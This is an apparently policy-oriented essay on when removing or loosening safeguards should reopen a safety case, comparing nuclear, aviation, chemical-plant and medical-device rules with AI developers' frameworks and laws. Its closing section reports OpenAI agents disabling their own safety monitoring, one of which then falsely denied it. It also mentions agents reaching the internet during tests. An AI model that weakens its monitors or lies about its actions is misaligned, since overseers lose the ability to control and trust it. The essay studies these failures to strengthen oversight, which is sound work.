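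NRC's *Regulatory Guide 1.177, Revision 2* (2021) is the current guide for operators who want a longer allowed outage time. It treats an added core-damage probability below 1 in a million as small for a single outage, and sets a separate limit for large early releases of radioactivity. The seven-day outage is within the core-damage limit, which would allow about nine days. The original 1998 version used a limit of 5 in 10 million, so the same outage would have been too long. The risk from the outage is the same under both versions, so the limit is partly a matter of policy.

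A limit on each outage doesn't restrict how often outages happen. Taking the pump out for seven days every quarter adds about 3 in a million per year to the plant's normal risk, an increase of almost a third. The NRC therefore also looks at the change in average yearly risk, and in its general guide on risk-informed changes it tells operators to track the cumulative effect.

Some plants may now calculate their own time limits from the equipment that is actually out, under a programme for which the NRC has written a model safety evaluation. The added risk is allowed to reach 1 in 100,000, which would take 91 days in the example. But the programme caps every outage at 30 days, which limits the damage if the risk model is wrong.

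The company with the coding agent could do the same calculation for its classifier. Over six months, the risk is 0.02% with the classifier on and 2% with only the sandbox, so each day without the classifier adds about 0.011%. The limit is 0.1%, so the company could switch the classifier off for about seven days in six months before reaching it. That figure is only as reliable as the sandbox's claimed rate of 1 in 1,000.

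### Which changes need the regulator's approval

An outage is supposed to end with the equipment back in service. For lasting changes, the main American rule is section 50.59 of the federal nuclear regulations, which eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* reproduces. It counts a removal as a change if it affects what a part of the plant is designed to do, how the plant does it, or the analysis showing that it will work. Unless the change also requires new technical specifications, the operator may go ahead without asking the NRC, provided the change would not:

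- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident, the likelihood of an equipment malfunction, or the consequences of either
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result
- exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that hold in radioactive material
- depart from the method of evaluation that the safety analysis used.

The operator has to write down why the change passes and send the NRC a summary at least every two years. The test decides only who must review a change beforehand, so a change that fails may still be safe, and the operator remains responsible for any change that passes. In *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), which explains the current version of the test, the NRC dropped the term "unreviewed safety question" because people had confused the need for approval with a finding about safety.

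Before 1999, the operator needed approval if a change might increase the probability or consequences of an accident at all. The NRC concluded that a strict reading of this burdened the industry with no clear benefit for safety. The new threshold, "more than minimal", is vaguer, but the NRC explained how it applies to several cases that matter for removals. An operator may take a component out for maintenance without this evaluation, but the NRC points out that a prolonged absence has the same effect as permanent removal. A change that breaks a commitment to keep systems duplicated, different in design or physically separate counts as more than minimal, without any need to calculate a probability. Changes to parts that the safety report doesn't mention can also need an evaluation. For example, new bearings need one if they affect the performance of a pump that the report describes.

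Without the restriction on changing the method, the NRC explains, an operator could revise its analysis, update the safety report, and then remove a safeguard without the approval it would otherwise have needed. The example company could do much the same by replacing its trial of 5,000 labelled commands with an easier set before loosening the classifier. Changing a safeguard and its test together should therefore always require an outside reviewer.

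For radiation doses, the NRC treats an increase as "minimal" if it uses up no more than 10% of the margin left below the regulatory limit. A larger increase needs approval. In one of the NRC's examples, the calculated dose to control-room staff in an accident rises from 4 to 4.5 rem (a unit of radiation dose), and the limit is 5 rem. The new dose is still within the limit, but the increase needs approval because the margin was 1 rem and the operator could add only 0.1 rem without it.

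The NRC is now making the test more flexible. In June 2026, it announced a guide that accepts a risk-informed method as an alternative to the criteria in section 50.59 (NRC, 2026). According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, a July proposal would let operators use calculated core-damage frequencies to show that an increase is minimal. Commenters had asked for something similar in 1998, but the NRC answered in 1999 that this would require more fundamental changes to the rule. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, was aiming for the commission to review a final version of the July proposal around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. In late October, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different measure as the first major reactor rule finalised under the executive order behind these reforms.

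The July proposal would also let operators make some changes to their methods of analysis without prior approval, if they use an NRC-approved validation programme. A good argument for this is that the present rule can penalise an operator for adopting a more accurate model. But the proposal would weaken the protection against operators changing the analysis first and the plant afterwards, and that protection would then depend largely on how strict the validation programmes are.

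### Flying with broken equipment

Airliners often take off with something broken. For each aircraft type, the aviation regulator approves a master list of equipment that may be out of action at departure, with the conditions for flying without it. Each airline bases its own *minimum equipment list* on the master list, and may make it stricter but not looser. Equipment the aircraft needs for safe flight must work unless it is on the airline's list.

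In the American system, an entry gives the number of units installed, the number needed for departure and a deadline for repair. The usual deadlines are three, ten or 120 days, and some items have their own. Many entries also require a compensating measure. An airliner with a broken engine generator, for instance, can typically leave only if the generator on its auxiliary power unit, a small extra engine in the tail, runs throughout the flight. Mechanics label the broken item so the crew knows about it, and the captain can still refuse to fly.

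Nobody can write an entry for every combination of faults, so the American master lists tell operators to consider how several broken items might interact and what would happen if something else failed during the flight.

A crash in Madrid in August 2008 exposed a weakness in such lists. Before take-off, the crew of a Spanair MD-82 noticed that a temperature probe's heater, which should come on only in the air, was running on the ground. Mechanics found that the list allowed the aircraft to fly without the heater if icing was unlikely, so they cut power to the heater. The pilots then tried to take off without extending the flaps and slats, which give a wing extra lift at low speed. The alarm that should have warned them didn't sound, and 154 people died. The heater and the alarm both relied on a relay that signalled whether the aircraft was on the ground. Spanish investigators thought a fault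 in the relay might explain both problems, but they couldn't prove it.

The entry assumed that the heater was broken, but it had been heating at the wrong time because of a fault somewhere else. Switching it off removed only the symptom. Likewise, a company whose classifier suddenly produces many false alarms should find out why before it uses a rule that permits switching the classifier off. The cause might be a fault in something the sandbox also relies on.

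### Bypasses and management of change in process plants

In a chemical plant or refinery, a *bypass* stops a safety device from acting, usually so that someone can test or repair it. Suppose a tank has a trip, a device that automatically stops the inflow when the level gets too high. The trip cannot work while a technician replaces its sensor, so the plant might keep filling the tank more slowly while an operator watches a separate gauge, ready to close the valve.

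IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in process plants, permits a plant to run with a trip bypassed only if a hazard analysis has found that the compensating measures reduce the risk enough. The plant must set a maximum time for each bypass, authorise it and record it in a log, so that the next shift can find out that the trip is off.

For lasting changes, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration has required a *management of change* procedure since 1992 at plants that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals. Before changing equipment, chemicals or procedures, the employer must consider the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and how long it will last, and settle who can authorise it. The employer must also train the affected workers before the process restarts. The requirement doesn't apply to a "replacement in kind", a part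 that meets the same specification as the old one.

Engineers often explain the need for these procedures with the explosion at Flixborough, England, which killed 28 people in June 1974. A reactor in a chain of six had cracked, so the plant removed it and connected its neighbours with a temporary pipe to restart production. The only drawing was a chalk sketch on the workshop floor, and nobody calculated the forces on the pipe. The pipe failed about two months later. People had seen the job as plumbing and didn't realise they were changing the design.

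The exemption for replacements in kind would be risky for AI. A new version of a classifier may have the same name and inputs and a better average score, but still miss commands the old one caught. The classifier's specification doesn't cover everything the safety case relies on. A company could reasonably exempt an identical copy on a new server, but not a retrained model.

### Change plans that a regulator has agreed in advance

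The closest existing rules for AI come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs a new review for a significant change to a device, which suits a scanner better than software it wants to retrain every few months. Since December 2022, the law has explicitly allowed a *predetermined change control plan*. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without further approval.

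FDA guidance from December 2024 on AI-enabled devices recommends that the plan contain three parts. A description lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. A protocol sets out the data, the retraining, the tests and the results a new version must achieve. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks. For software that flags suspected strokes on brain scans, a plan might allow retraining on scans from new hospitals if the new version misses no more strokes than the old one on a fixed set of cases. If a version fails that test, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan.

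The manufacturer is supposed to compare each modified version with the device before any of the changes, and to describe the combined effect of all the changes. The law sets a similar rule for manufacturers who seek clearance on the grounds that their product is equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change plan, they must compare their product with the version the FDA originally cleared, not one later changed under the plan.

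A plan like this would suit a safeguard that a developer expects to adjust often, such as a classifier's threshold. The developer could agree in advance on a range of settings and the test each new setting must pass. The plan would be less suitable for an emergency, because emergencies are hard to plan for in enough detail.

### What the rules have in common

| Feature | Nuclear plant | Airliner | Process plant | AI-enabled medical device |
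|---|---|---|---|---|
| List made in advance | Technical specifications | Minimum equipment list | Bypass procedures | Planned changes |
| Time limit | Usually hours to weeks | Often 3, 10 or 120 days | Maximum bypass time | None |
| Compensating measures | Checks on remaining equipment | Special crew or maintenance procedures | Whatever the hazard analysis requires | Tests before release |
| Control of combinations | Much shorter limits, or shutdown | Conditions on other equipment | Hazard analysis | Assessment of combined effects |
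| If the conditions aren't met | Shut down | Stay on the ground | Restore the device or stop | Keep the current version |

The list matters because people write it before an outage. An engineer who decides in advance how long a plant can run without a generator has no repair crew waiting and no production target to miss. During an outage, the same engineer would be under pressure to find that one more day is safe. Similarly, a company would probably set stricter conditions for dropping approval prompts if it set them a year before its staff grew tired of the prompts.

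If a safeguard can be removed only for a set time, and there is a rule about what happens when that time expires, the person who wants it off has to justify every extension. Without a time limit, it stays off until somebody objects and proves that it is needed. The medical plans have no time limit because they cover lasting improvements, so they are a poor model for a safeguard that someone intends to restore.

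The equipment itself also has to restore the safeguard by default. In December 2005, a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield depot in England, causing a huge explosion. The tank had an independent switch that should have stopped the filling. The switch had a test lever, which had to be padlocked in the working position. The staff didn't know what the padlock was for and hadn't fitted it, so the switch didn't work. A lever that sprang back by itself would have avoided this. The equivalent for the coding agent is an exemption that expires automatically, so nobody has to remember to cancel it.

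### How removals add up at Bhopal

On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate, a very toxic liquid, at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The reaction heated the tank until about 40 tonnes escaped, and the gas killed thousands of people. The plant had a refrigeration system to keep the liquid cold, a scrubber to neutralise escaping vapour and a flare to burn it. Managers had shut down the refrigeration in June. The scrubber had been on standby since October, when the plant stopped making the chemical. Workers had disconnected the flare because of a corroded pipe. Staff turned on water sprays, but the jets couldn't reach high enough to hit the escaping gas.

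Working equipment might not have prevented the disaster. The scrubber and the flare were probably too small for a release of this size. Refrigeration would have helped more, because the reaction would have started more slowly in a cold tank, giving the staff more time.

Each of these removals is easy to defend if the other systems are working. An engineer looking at the plant's drawings could argue that the flare was not essential for a few weeks because the tank was cold and the scrubber would deal with any leak, when in fact the tank was warm and the scrubber was on standby. Stopping production also made the equipment seem less necessary, although the tanks were still full. The removals would have been much harder to defend if someone had been required to read a log of everything out of service before approving the next one.

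### The Nimrod Review and the aircraft that was "safe anyway"

A plant or aircraft can also become more dangerous slowly, through changes made years apart. In September 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot air duct, in a compartment with no equipment to detect or put out a fire. The *Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, traced the danger to three stages in the aircraft's history. The original 1960s design put a hot duct close to fuel. About ten years later, a modification added another hot duct. In 1989, a permanent in-flight refuelling system created a new way for fuel to spill.

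BAE Systems, the Nimrod's manufacturer, had prepared a safety case for the aircraft in the years before the accident, and it should have caught the combination. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for about 30 years, so the work became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open when it handed its work over.

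The Nimrod's flying record was weaker evidence than it looked, because much of it came from the years before 1989, when the aircraft didn't have the permanent refuelling system. The version flying in 2006 had a much shorter record than the one people had in mind. AI developers could easily make the same mistake, because a product keeps its name while its model and safeguards change. A product that has gone two years without an incident may have had its current settings for only three weeks.

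### Judging each change twice

At Bhopal, somebody needed to compare each safeguard's removal with the plant as it stood that day. Section 50.59 requires this comparison at nuclear plants. The NRC explains that an operator must judge a proposed change against the existing plant, including changes not yet in the safety report, rather than against the plant as first licensed.

This comparison alone doesn't stop slow drift. Suppose an operator makes a series of changes, each of which uses the full 10% of the remaining dose margin. Every change is minimal, and the margin shrinks by a tenth each time:

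| Changes made | Original margin left |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 7 | 48% |
| 22 | 10% |

The shrinking steps provide some protection because they keep the dose from exceeding the limit, and lower guideline values for certain accidents add more. Accident frequencies have no similar protection. The NRC doesn't count a change as an increase if its effect is too small to distinguish from the uncertainty in the estimate. If 35 changes each raise an accident's frequency by 2%, together they double it, even though no single change is likely to be noticeable.

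To catch this, a reviewer has to compare the whole current configuration with the last fully assessed one. Comparing each change with that baseline separately isn't enough, because each comparison assumes the other safeguards are still in place. The example company made this mistake when it separately approved dropping the prompts and loosening the classifier.

Comparing a change only with the original baseline has its own drawback, because an operator could give up an improvement without any review. While the NRC was writing the 1999 rule, some commenters complained that an improvement could count against them later. Suppose an operator lowers a calculated dose from 60 to 25 rem, with a limit of 300, and afterwards wants to go back to 60. The increase of 35 is more than 10% of the remaining margin of 275, so the operator needs approval, although the plant would be no worse than before the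 improvement. Requiring approval is still useful, because other people may have come to rely on the lower figure.

The baseline has to change eventually, because a developer that releases a new model every few months would soon be comparing its system with one that nobody uses. The sensible time to reset it is when somebody reviews a complete new safety case. If the developer resets the baseline after every approved change, it is back to comparing each configuration only with the previous one.

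### Borrowing the rules for AI

The main objection to using these rules for AI is that they come from fields where engineers know roughly how often things fail. Thousands of diesel generators have long operating records, but nobody has comparable records for a classifier that is four months old. Even with such records, AI would differ because an attacker can deliberately act while a safeguard is off. Three days without one generator is a small risk because the other is unlikely to fail in that time, whereas an attacker who learns that a classifier is off may need only an hour.

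Capable agents make the time limit less useful even when nobody means harm. When OpenAI resumed its hacking tests in July 2026, its agents reached the internet within about a day. In the example, the seven-day allowance for the classifier assumes that dangerous commands arrive at a steady rate and that the sandbox stops all but 1 in 1,000. If an agent keeps trying until it finds a way through, the risk isn't proportional to time.

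This objection invalidates the risk arithmetic, but most of the rules don't depend on it. When reviewers licensed the older American reactors, they sorted accidents into broad groups by how often they might happen. For equipment, the NRC notes, they generally assumed a failure and checked whether the design could handle it, without estimating how likely the failure was. The 1999 version of section 50.59 likewise doesn't require calculations. Nuclear engineers had time limits, lists and rules about duplicated systems before they had good risk models.

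The objection applies least to controlling which safeguards can be off together. A company needs only a dependency map to know that the classifier and the sandbox must never be off at the same time. Restoring safeguards by default also holds up, since an exemption that expires is useful whatever the failure rates are. Compensating measures are worth keeping, but the company has to test the substitute on the cases that the remaining safeguards miss, because a general test would make it look more effective than it is.

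A list made in advance is still valuable, but it may go out of date with each new AI model, while an airline can use much the same list for years. It may also need to be confidential. There is little harm in passengers knowing which lights a plane can fly without, but a public timetable of when a classifier is off would help attackers.

Time limits remain useful mainly because they force a decision. A company can't calculate that four hours are safe and five are not, but a short limit prevents a temporary removal from becoming permanent through neglect. The limits should be much shorter than those calculated from average rates.

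The permission to make "minimal" changes without asking anyone transfers worst to AI, because ten percent of a margin means little if nobody has measured the margin. The criteria that don't use numbers suit AI better. A company could require independent review whenever a removal reduces the number of separate safeguards against a danger, makes a new kind of accident possible, or comes with a change to the tests.

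AI companies have one advantage over all these industries. A reactor needs cooling for a long time after it shuts down, and an aircraft can't stop in the air. For most AI systems, including the coding agent, stopping is safe and costs mainly time, though it would be different for a model that hospitals or power companies relied on. The example company can therefore make stopping the answer in more cases than an airline could:

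| Safeguard out | Longest time | While it is out | Never together with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | 5 days | A tested reviewer model decides, in working hours only | Classifier or log review out |
| Classifier | 4 hours | The agent may read files but not run commands | Any other safeguard out |
| Log review | 2 days | Logging continues, and staff read the backlog afterwards | Any other safeguard out |
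| Sandbox | None | The agent stops | – |

These time limits are judgements, and the company should shorten them if staff keep using all the time allowed. Debug mode isn't on the list because it removes several safeguards at once, so nobody may use it while the agent is running. Refusal training isn't on the list either, because removing it means using a different model, which needs a new safety case. Each entry applies only when staff have recently tested the remaining safeguards. After the third removal in six months, even if all three stayed within their limits, someone outside the team should compare the agent's current set-up with the one in the last fully reviewed safety case.

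## What AI developers and laws require when a safeguard changes

When someone removes a safeguard, the safety case can by default either stand until someone shows that the removal invalidated it, or lapse until someone shows that it is still valid.

Suppose the example company's engineers turn off the approval prompts on a Friday evening, and nobody thinks about the safety case until Monday. If the case stands by default, the coding agent keeps running all weekend. If the case lapses, the agent stops on Friday and stays off until someone makes a new argument. A careful reviewer might reach the same conclusion either way, but the default determines who has to do the work and what happens if nobody does it.

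Letting a safety case lapse whenever a safeguard changes is safer than letting it stand until somebody objects, but it takes more staff time. If a company changes 50 settings in six months and each check takes half a day, its staff spend 25 working days on reviews, most of which will find nothing. A case that stands by default requires no work until somebody objects, but that person has to notice the change, understand what it affects and be willing to speak up. Buhl and colleagues' definition, which ties a safety case to particular safeguards, implies that the case should lapse. Developers' rules and the laws are mostly closer to letting it stand.

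### OpenAI's guidelines for training

The strictest published rules are in the guidelines that OpenAI issued on 28 September 2026. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, so permission to train is something a team has to earn. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure:

1. The training team writes a safety case that covers alignment training, containment and live monitoring.
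2. Another member of staff writes a dissent, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the chief scientist, the head of safety and a head or vice-president of research, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time.
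5. If a new problem might invalidate the case, such as a newly found security flaw, staff have a plan ready to pause every affected run immediately.

The last step is the closest to a lapsing default, because the run stops even if a problem only might invalidate the case. But it works better for faults than for removals, because people recognize a security flaw as a problem but usually think loosening a classifier is harmless. If the team that wants the change also decides whether it might invalidate the case, the plan will rarely take effect. The dissent has a similar limit. The dissenter tests the case before the run, and so will miss a safeguard loosened in the third week unless the team reopens the case.

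Giving each leader a veto can protect better than a majority vote. If three leaders each have a 50% chance of spotting a fatal flaw, and they miss flaws independently, at least one will spot it and can stop the run 87.5% of the time. A majority vote would stop the run only 50% of the time. But the leaders read the same safety case and the same dissent, so they will often miss the same things, and the benefit is probably smaller.

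Whether the automatic pause takes effect depends on what counts as a response to an alert. OpenAI's August rule is stricter, giving staff 30 minutes to determine whether an alert is false. It would have stopped the run that OpenAI's responders let continue in June, because nobody could have shown that the alert was false. A pause triggered only by unacknowledged alerts would not have stopped it. Under the August rule, permission to continue expires, and the developer should apply the same rule to safeguard removals.

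The guidelines also hold the leader of a run accountable for its safety case in performance reviews, and they let internal overseers see the case and auditors check it. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when they came out. They cover training runs, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were being tested at the time.

### What OpenAI says is in force

OpenAI's November account describes rules it already uses, and 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article, summarises the account in detail. A model moves through three stages: research in a sealed environment, use by OpenAI's own staff, and release to customers. Before each move, a safety review examines the model and its safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group may check these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

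This review treats the change of stage as a new configuration, which is sensible because the main safeguards change too. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on containment and monitoring. When staff start using the model for their daily work, it can reach the internet, the company's chat system and its source code, so OpenAI has to rely more on alignment, classifiers and monitoring. In effect, OpenAI removes most of the containment on purpose and makes a new argument for doing without it. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, adds in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that Astra, the company's next major model at the time, had to pass an alignment evaluation before wider internal use.

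Removing a safeguard within a stage would not trigger the review that comes with a move between stages. For example, OpenAI generally requires employees who use its coding tool, Codex, to have an automatic reviewer check risky actions. Exempting one team would leave the model in the same stage, as would monitoring fewer runs, although 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI now monitors all of its frontier models' output during research and internal use.

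Frontier models' research output is one part of the system that does lapse by default. It stops if a central service called Control Room goes down. Control Room can also stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The stop works in the computers that run the model, so it doesn't depend on a researcher having written a stop function into a program. The 35 seconds start when someone gives the order. If the reviewer in the September escape had ordered a stop at once, the run would have ended after about 19 minutes instead of two and a half hours.

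Control Room is a good model for other safeguards. A company could likewise set up its monitoring so that a model produces no output unless the monitor is working. Turning off the monitor to save computing power would then stop the work, and anyone who wanted it off would have to ask for an exception.

OpenAI investigates broken safeguards whether or not they caused harm, and tells outsiders about them where it considers this possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. Because these rules cover safeguards that fail, a manager's decision to loosen a working one is not an incident, and there may be nothing to publish until something goes wrong.

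OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for the most dangerous capabilities. If a model reaches the highest risk level, "Critical", the policy requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified standards for adequate safeguards, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). This wording could allow work to resume once the standards are specified but before the safeguards exist. The halt also depends on the model's capability, so weakening a safeguard around the same model would not trigger it. Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI is rewriting the framework.

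### Anthropic's policy and risk reports

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, introduced in 2023, was the first framework of this kind, and the company changed it substantially in February 2026. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promises in version 3.0 to keep certain protections whatever its competitors do. For models that could help with chemical or biological weapons, these include classifiers, access controls and security measures. Dropping the biology classifier would therefore break the policy, even if someone had a good argument that the remaining safeguards were enough.

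The policy contains no comparable promise for most other safeguards. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk, and explains why the company decided to go ahead. If Anthropic loosened a safeguard the week after a report, readers might not find out for almost six months. If it removed a safeguard and restored it between two reports, the change might never appear in either. Regular reports do help with slow drift, because they describe the whole system, not just the latest change.

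At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance, and staff can report possible violations anonymously. An outside party checks once a year whether the company has followed its main procedures. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, have to approve a Risk Report only if the decision to proceed rests partly on *marginal* risk, the risk Anthropic adds to what other developers already cause. Staff with ordinary clearance see the report without redactions. Outsiders review it only if a model is extremely capable and Anthropic has redacted a lot.

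The board's role here makes sense because changing the top claim can change the company's standard, which is a bigger decision than removing any one safeguard. Suppose the example company replaces its top claim, "the risk is below 0.1%", with "the agent adds little to the risk from our competitors' agents". The new claim can stay true while every safeguard gets weaker, as long as the competitors' safeguards get weaker too. OpenAI's framework has had a similar provision since 2025. It allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but the company must first confirm that the risks have changed.

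Version 3.0 also dropped two things that would have forced a new argument. Anthropic no longer implies that it will pause if it can't keep risks acceptable. It also no longer promises to write an "affirmative case" when its models can do the work of a junior researcher, although its Risk Reports may contain some of the same analysis. Williams and Freund worry that without the promise to pause, Anthropic is more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They still viewed the new policy fairly positively, because they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused and because no other developer explained its decisions in such a structured way. They point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

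For safeguard removals, the reports seem to be an improvement, but the loss of the pause seems to be a drawback. Readers can learn from a report that a safeguard is gone and that the risk is now higher, but if the company goes ahead anyway, they can only complain.

### Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind comes closest to using safety cases in the traditional way. Under the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches a "critical capability level" needs a safety case before general release, and a corporate governance body must find that case adequate. The same requirement applies to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, governance bodies also review and approve the company's response plan when a model approaches a critical level.

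After release, Google DeepMind regularly updates the safety case as red-teaming and new threat analysis turn up problems, and it may change the safeguards to keep them adequate. A new jailbreak (a way to talk a model out of its restrictions) would lead to an update. But the governance body's approval depends on capability levels and releases, so loosening one safeguard on a released model doesn't by itself send the case back for approval. The framework's provision for informing governments also focuses on models that pose a serious unmitigated risk, and removing a modest part of the safeguards would fall well short of that.

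### The European code

The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Fortune notes that the Act itself requires the largest developers to have some policy of this kind. Of the public rules, the code most explicitly requires developers to reopen a safety argument.

A developer that signs the code writes a report on each covered model, explaining why its risks are acceptable and how large the safety margin is. The report also has to list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would stop being true, which is much like writing down defeaters in advance. If a higher classifier miss rate is one of those conditions, loosening the classifier could trigger an update even if nobody has been harmed.

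The developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the explanation has been "materially undermined". The code's examples include new capabilities, new tools, different uses and serious incidents. Before releasing a deliberate change to a model on the market, the developer must complete the update and a full risk assessment. It must also reassess its whole safety framework if its safeguards have become, or are likely to become, materially less effective. It must send updates to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a record of what changed and why.

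The strictest of these duties, to finish the work before the change takes effect, applies to changes to the *model*. Classifiers, approval prompts and logs are outside the model, so a developer could argue that turning one off doesn't change the model, and then update the report afterwards, within a "reasonable" time. The developer also decides for itself whether a removal is material. And because the duties apply to models on the market, they are hard to apply to a research model that the company never intends to sell.

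OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document for complying with the code, covers models in outside use. It covers internal use only "in some cases", for risks that come from models getting around oversight. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* lists two events that require an update: a material change in a model's capabilities and a new integration that raises risk. Weakening a safeguard also raises risk, so it belongs on the list too.

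### Three American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer decides when to update it and when a model has changed enough to need a new public report. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. Developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

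The law requires developers to disclose changes to their policy, but not changes to a safeguard when the policy stays the same. A developer that promises only "appropriate classifiers" in its framework can loosen them without publishing anything. If it had promised a classifier that misses at most 1 dangerous request in 100, loosening it to miss 1 in 10 would break the developer's own rules and therefore the law. Because only precise promises create legal risk, developers have an unfortunate incentive to keep their frameworks vague.

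New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is closely modelled on California's law. The main difference is that developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Faster reporting is useful after harm or a serious loss of control, but neither law counts removing a safeguard as an incident if it has had no consequences yet.

Unlike the other two, Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits of large frontier developers every year, starting in 2028, and is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor could find removals that never changed the published framework by reading the records of what was switched off and when, but would miss most of them by only comparing the framework with the developer's written procedures. A yearly audit also comes too late to inform the decision to remove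 a safeguard.

| Rule | Does removing one safeguard trigger a review? | Who decides | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training guidelines | If staff think it might invalidate the case | Senior leaders, each with a veto | Internal overseers and auditors |
| OpenAI's November account | Only at the next change of stage | Safety review, overseen by a board committee | The public, about some failures |
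| Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 | No, but some safeguards must stay | Anthropic, with its board and trust in special cases | Staff and the public, in the next Risk Report |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Not by itself | A corporate governance body | Governments, about serious unmitigated risks |
| EU code | If it materially undermines the explanation | The developer | The AI Office |
| California and New York | Only if the published framework or the model changes enough | The developer | The public and the state |
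| Illinois | No, but a yearly audit may find it | The developer | The auditor |

None of these rules makes a safety case lapse whenever a safeguard changes. The EU code comes closest among the public rules, and OpenAI's training guidelines among the companies' own. The weak point in both is that the people who want the change decide whether it is important enough to count.

### A security requirement that Anthropic narrowed before a release

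In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed what its AI Safety Level 3 protections had to withstand, eight days before it announced them together with the model Claude Opus 4. The old standard covered employees who tried to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The new one excluded any employee with access to "systems that process model weights". Anthropic called these people sophisticated insiders and described the change as minor.

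Anthropic had the protections partly because Opus 4 might help an amateur make a chemical or biological weapon, but it thought amateurs were unlikely to steal the model. The other danger was a model that could do the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic, and the company did not think this danger depended on theft either.

Critics replied that nobody outside Anthropic knew how many employees the exception covered. If it covered everyone who worked with the weights outside a tightly restricted interface, that could be a large share of the technical staff. Anthropic still claimed to be well protected against organised criminals, but the critics pointed out that criminals often get in by hacking an insider and using that person's access, so a company that isn't protected against insiders is also less protected against criminals. They also argued that someone might steal the model for reasons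 unrelated to weapons, and that it could then spread to people who would misuse it.

The timing of the change bothered the critics as much as its substance. Anthropic's rules required the protections to be in place as soon as the company could no longer rule out that a model needed them. If Anthropic met the old standard, it had no obvious reason to change it a week before the release. The reason might have been innocent. Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep, or a late security assessment might have found a gap. But outsiders could not tell whether something like this had happened or whether Anthropic had missed its own standard and changed the standard as a result. Still, the critics did not think the immediate danger was very great, and they considered other developers' commitments worse.

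Defenders of the change also argued, fairly, that a company writing a policy years ahead will understand the risks better as the decision approaches. It will sometimes conclude, without bias, that a requirement was too strict, so late changes are to be expected. But outsiders can learn very little from a late change, since an honest company and a careless one would both make it. One suggestion was a public comment period before any change to a safety policy.

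The critics seem to have been right that the claim about outside criminals depended on the claim about insiders. Anthropic explained why theft mattered less, but not why the first claim still held without the second. There is too little evidence to say whether Anthropic had broken its own policy.

Today's laws would have helped only a little. Under the EU code's five-day rule, the AI Office would have received the new version about a day before the release, and California's 30-day deadline would have fallen about three weeks after it. Anthropic listed the change on its public page of policy updates no later than either rule would have required, and neither rule would have made the company get outside agreement. American nuclear regulators, by contrast, must approve some changes to a plant's method of safety analysis. A simple equivalent for AI would be to judge each release by the standard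 that applied a few months earlier, unless an outside reviewer accepts the new one.

### Agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring

People decided on every removal described so far in this section, but AI agents have also weakened safeguards themselves. On 20 October 2026, OpenAI described two recent cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. ABC News reports in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

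It is plausible that the agent turned off the monitoring only to finish its job. An agent working to finish a job treats whatever slows it down as an obstacle, and a monitor can look like any other faulty service. Claude Code's automatic reviewer made similar mistakes about what users had agreed to. The agent's false denial is harder to explain as an attempt to finish the job, because by then it had nothing left to finish, and an accurate answer would have let staff turn the monitoring back on.

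For the safety case, the agents' motive matters less than their ability to do this. If an agent can weaken the monitor, the claim that the monitor will catch a misbehaving agent depends on the agent behaving well, so the two claims aren't independent. The procedures for reviewing removals don't help much, because each begins with a person proposing a change, and a leader has no chance to veto a change that nobody submits.

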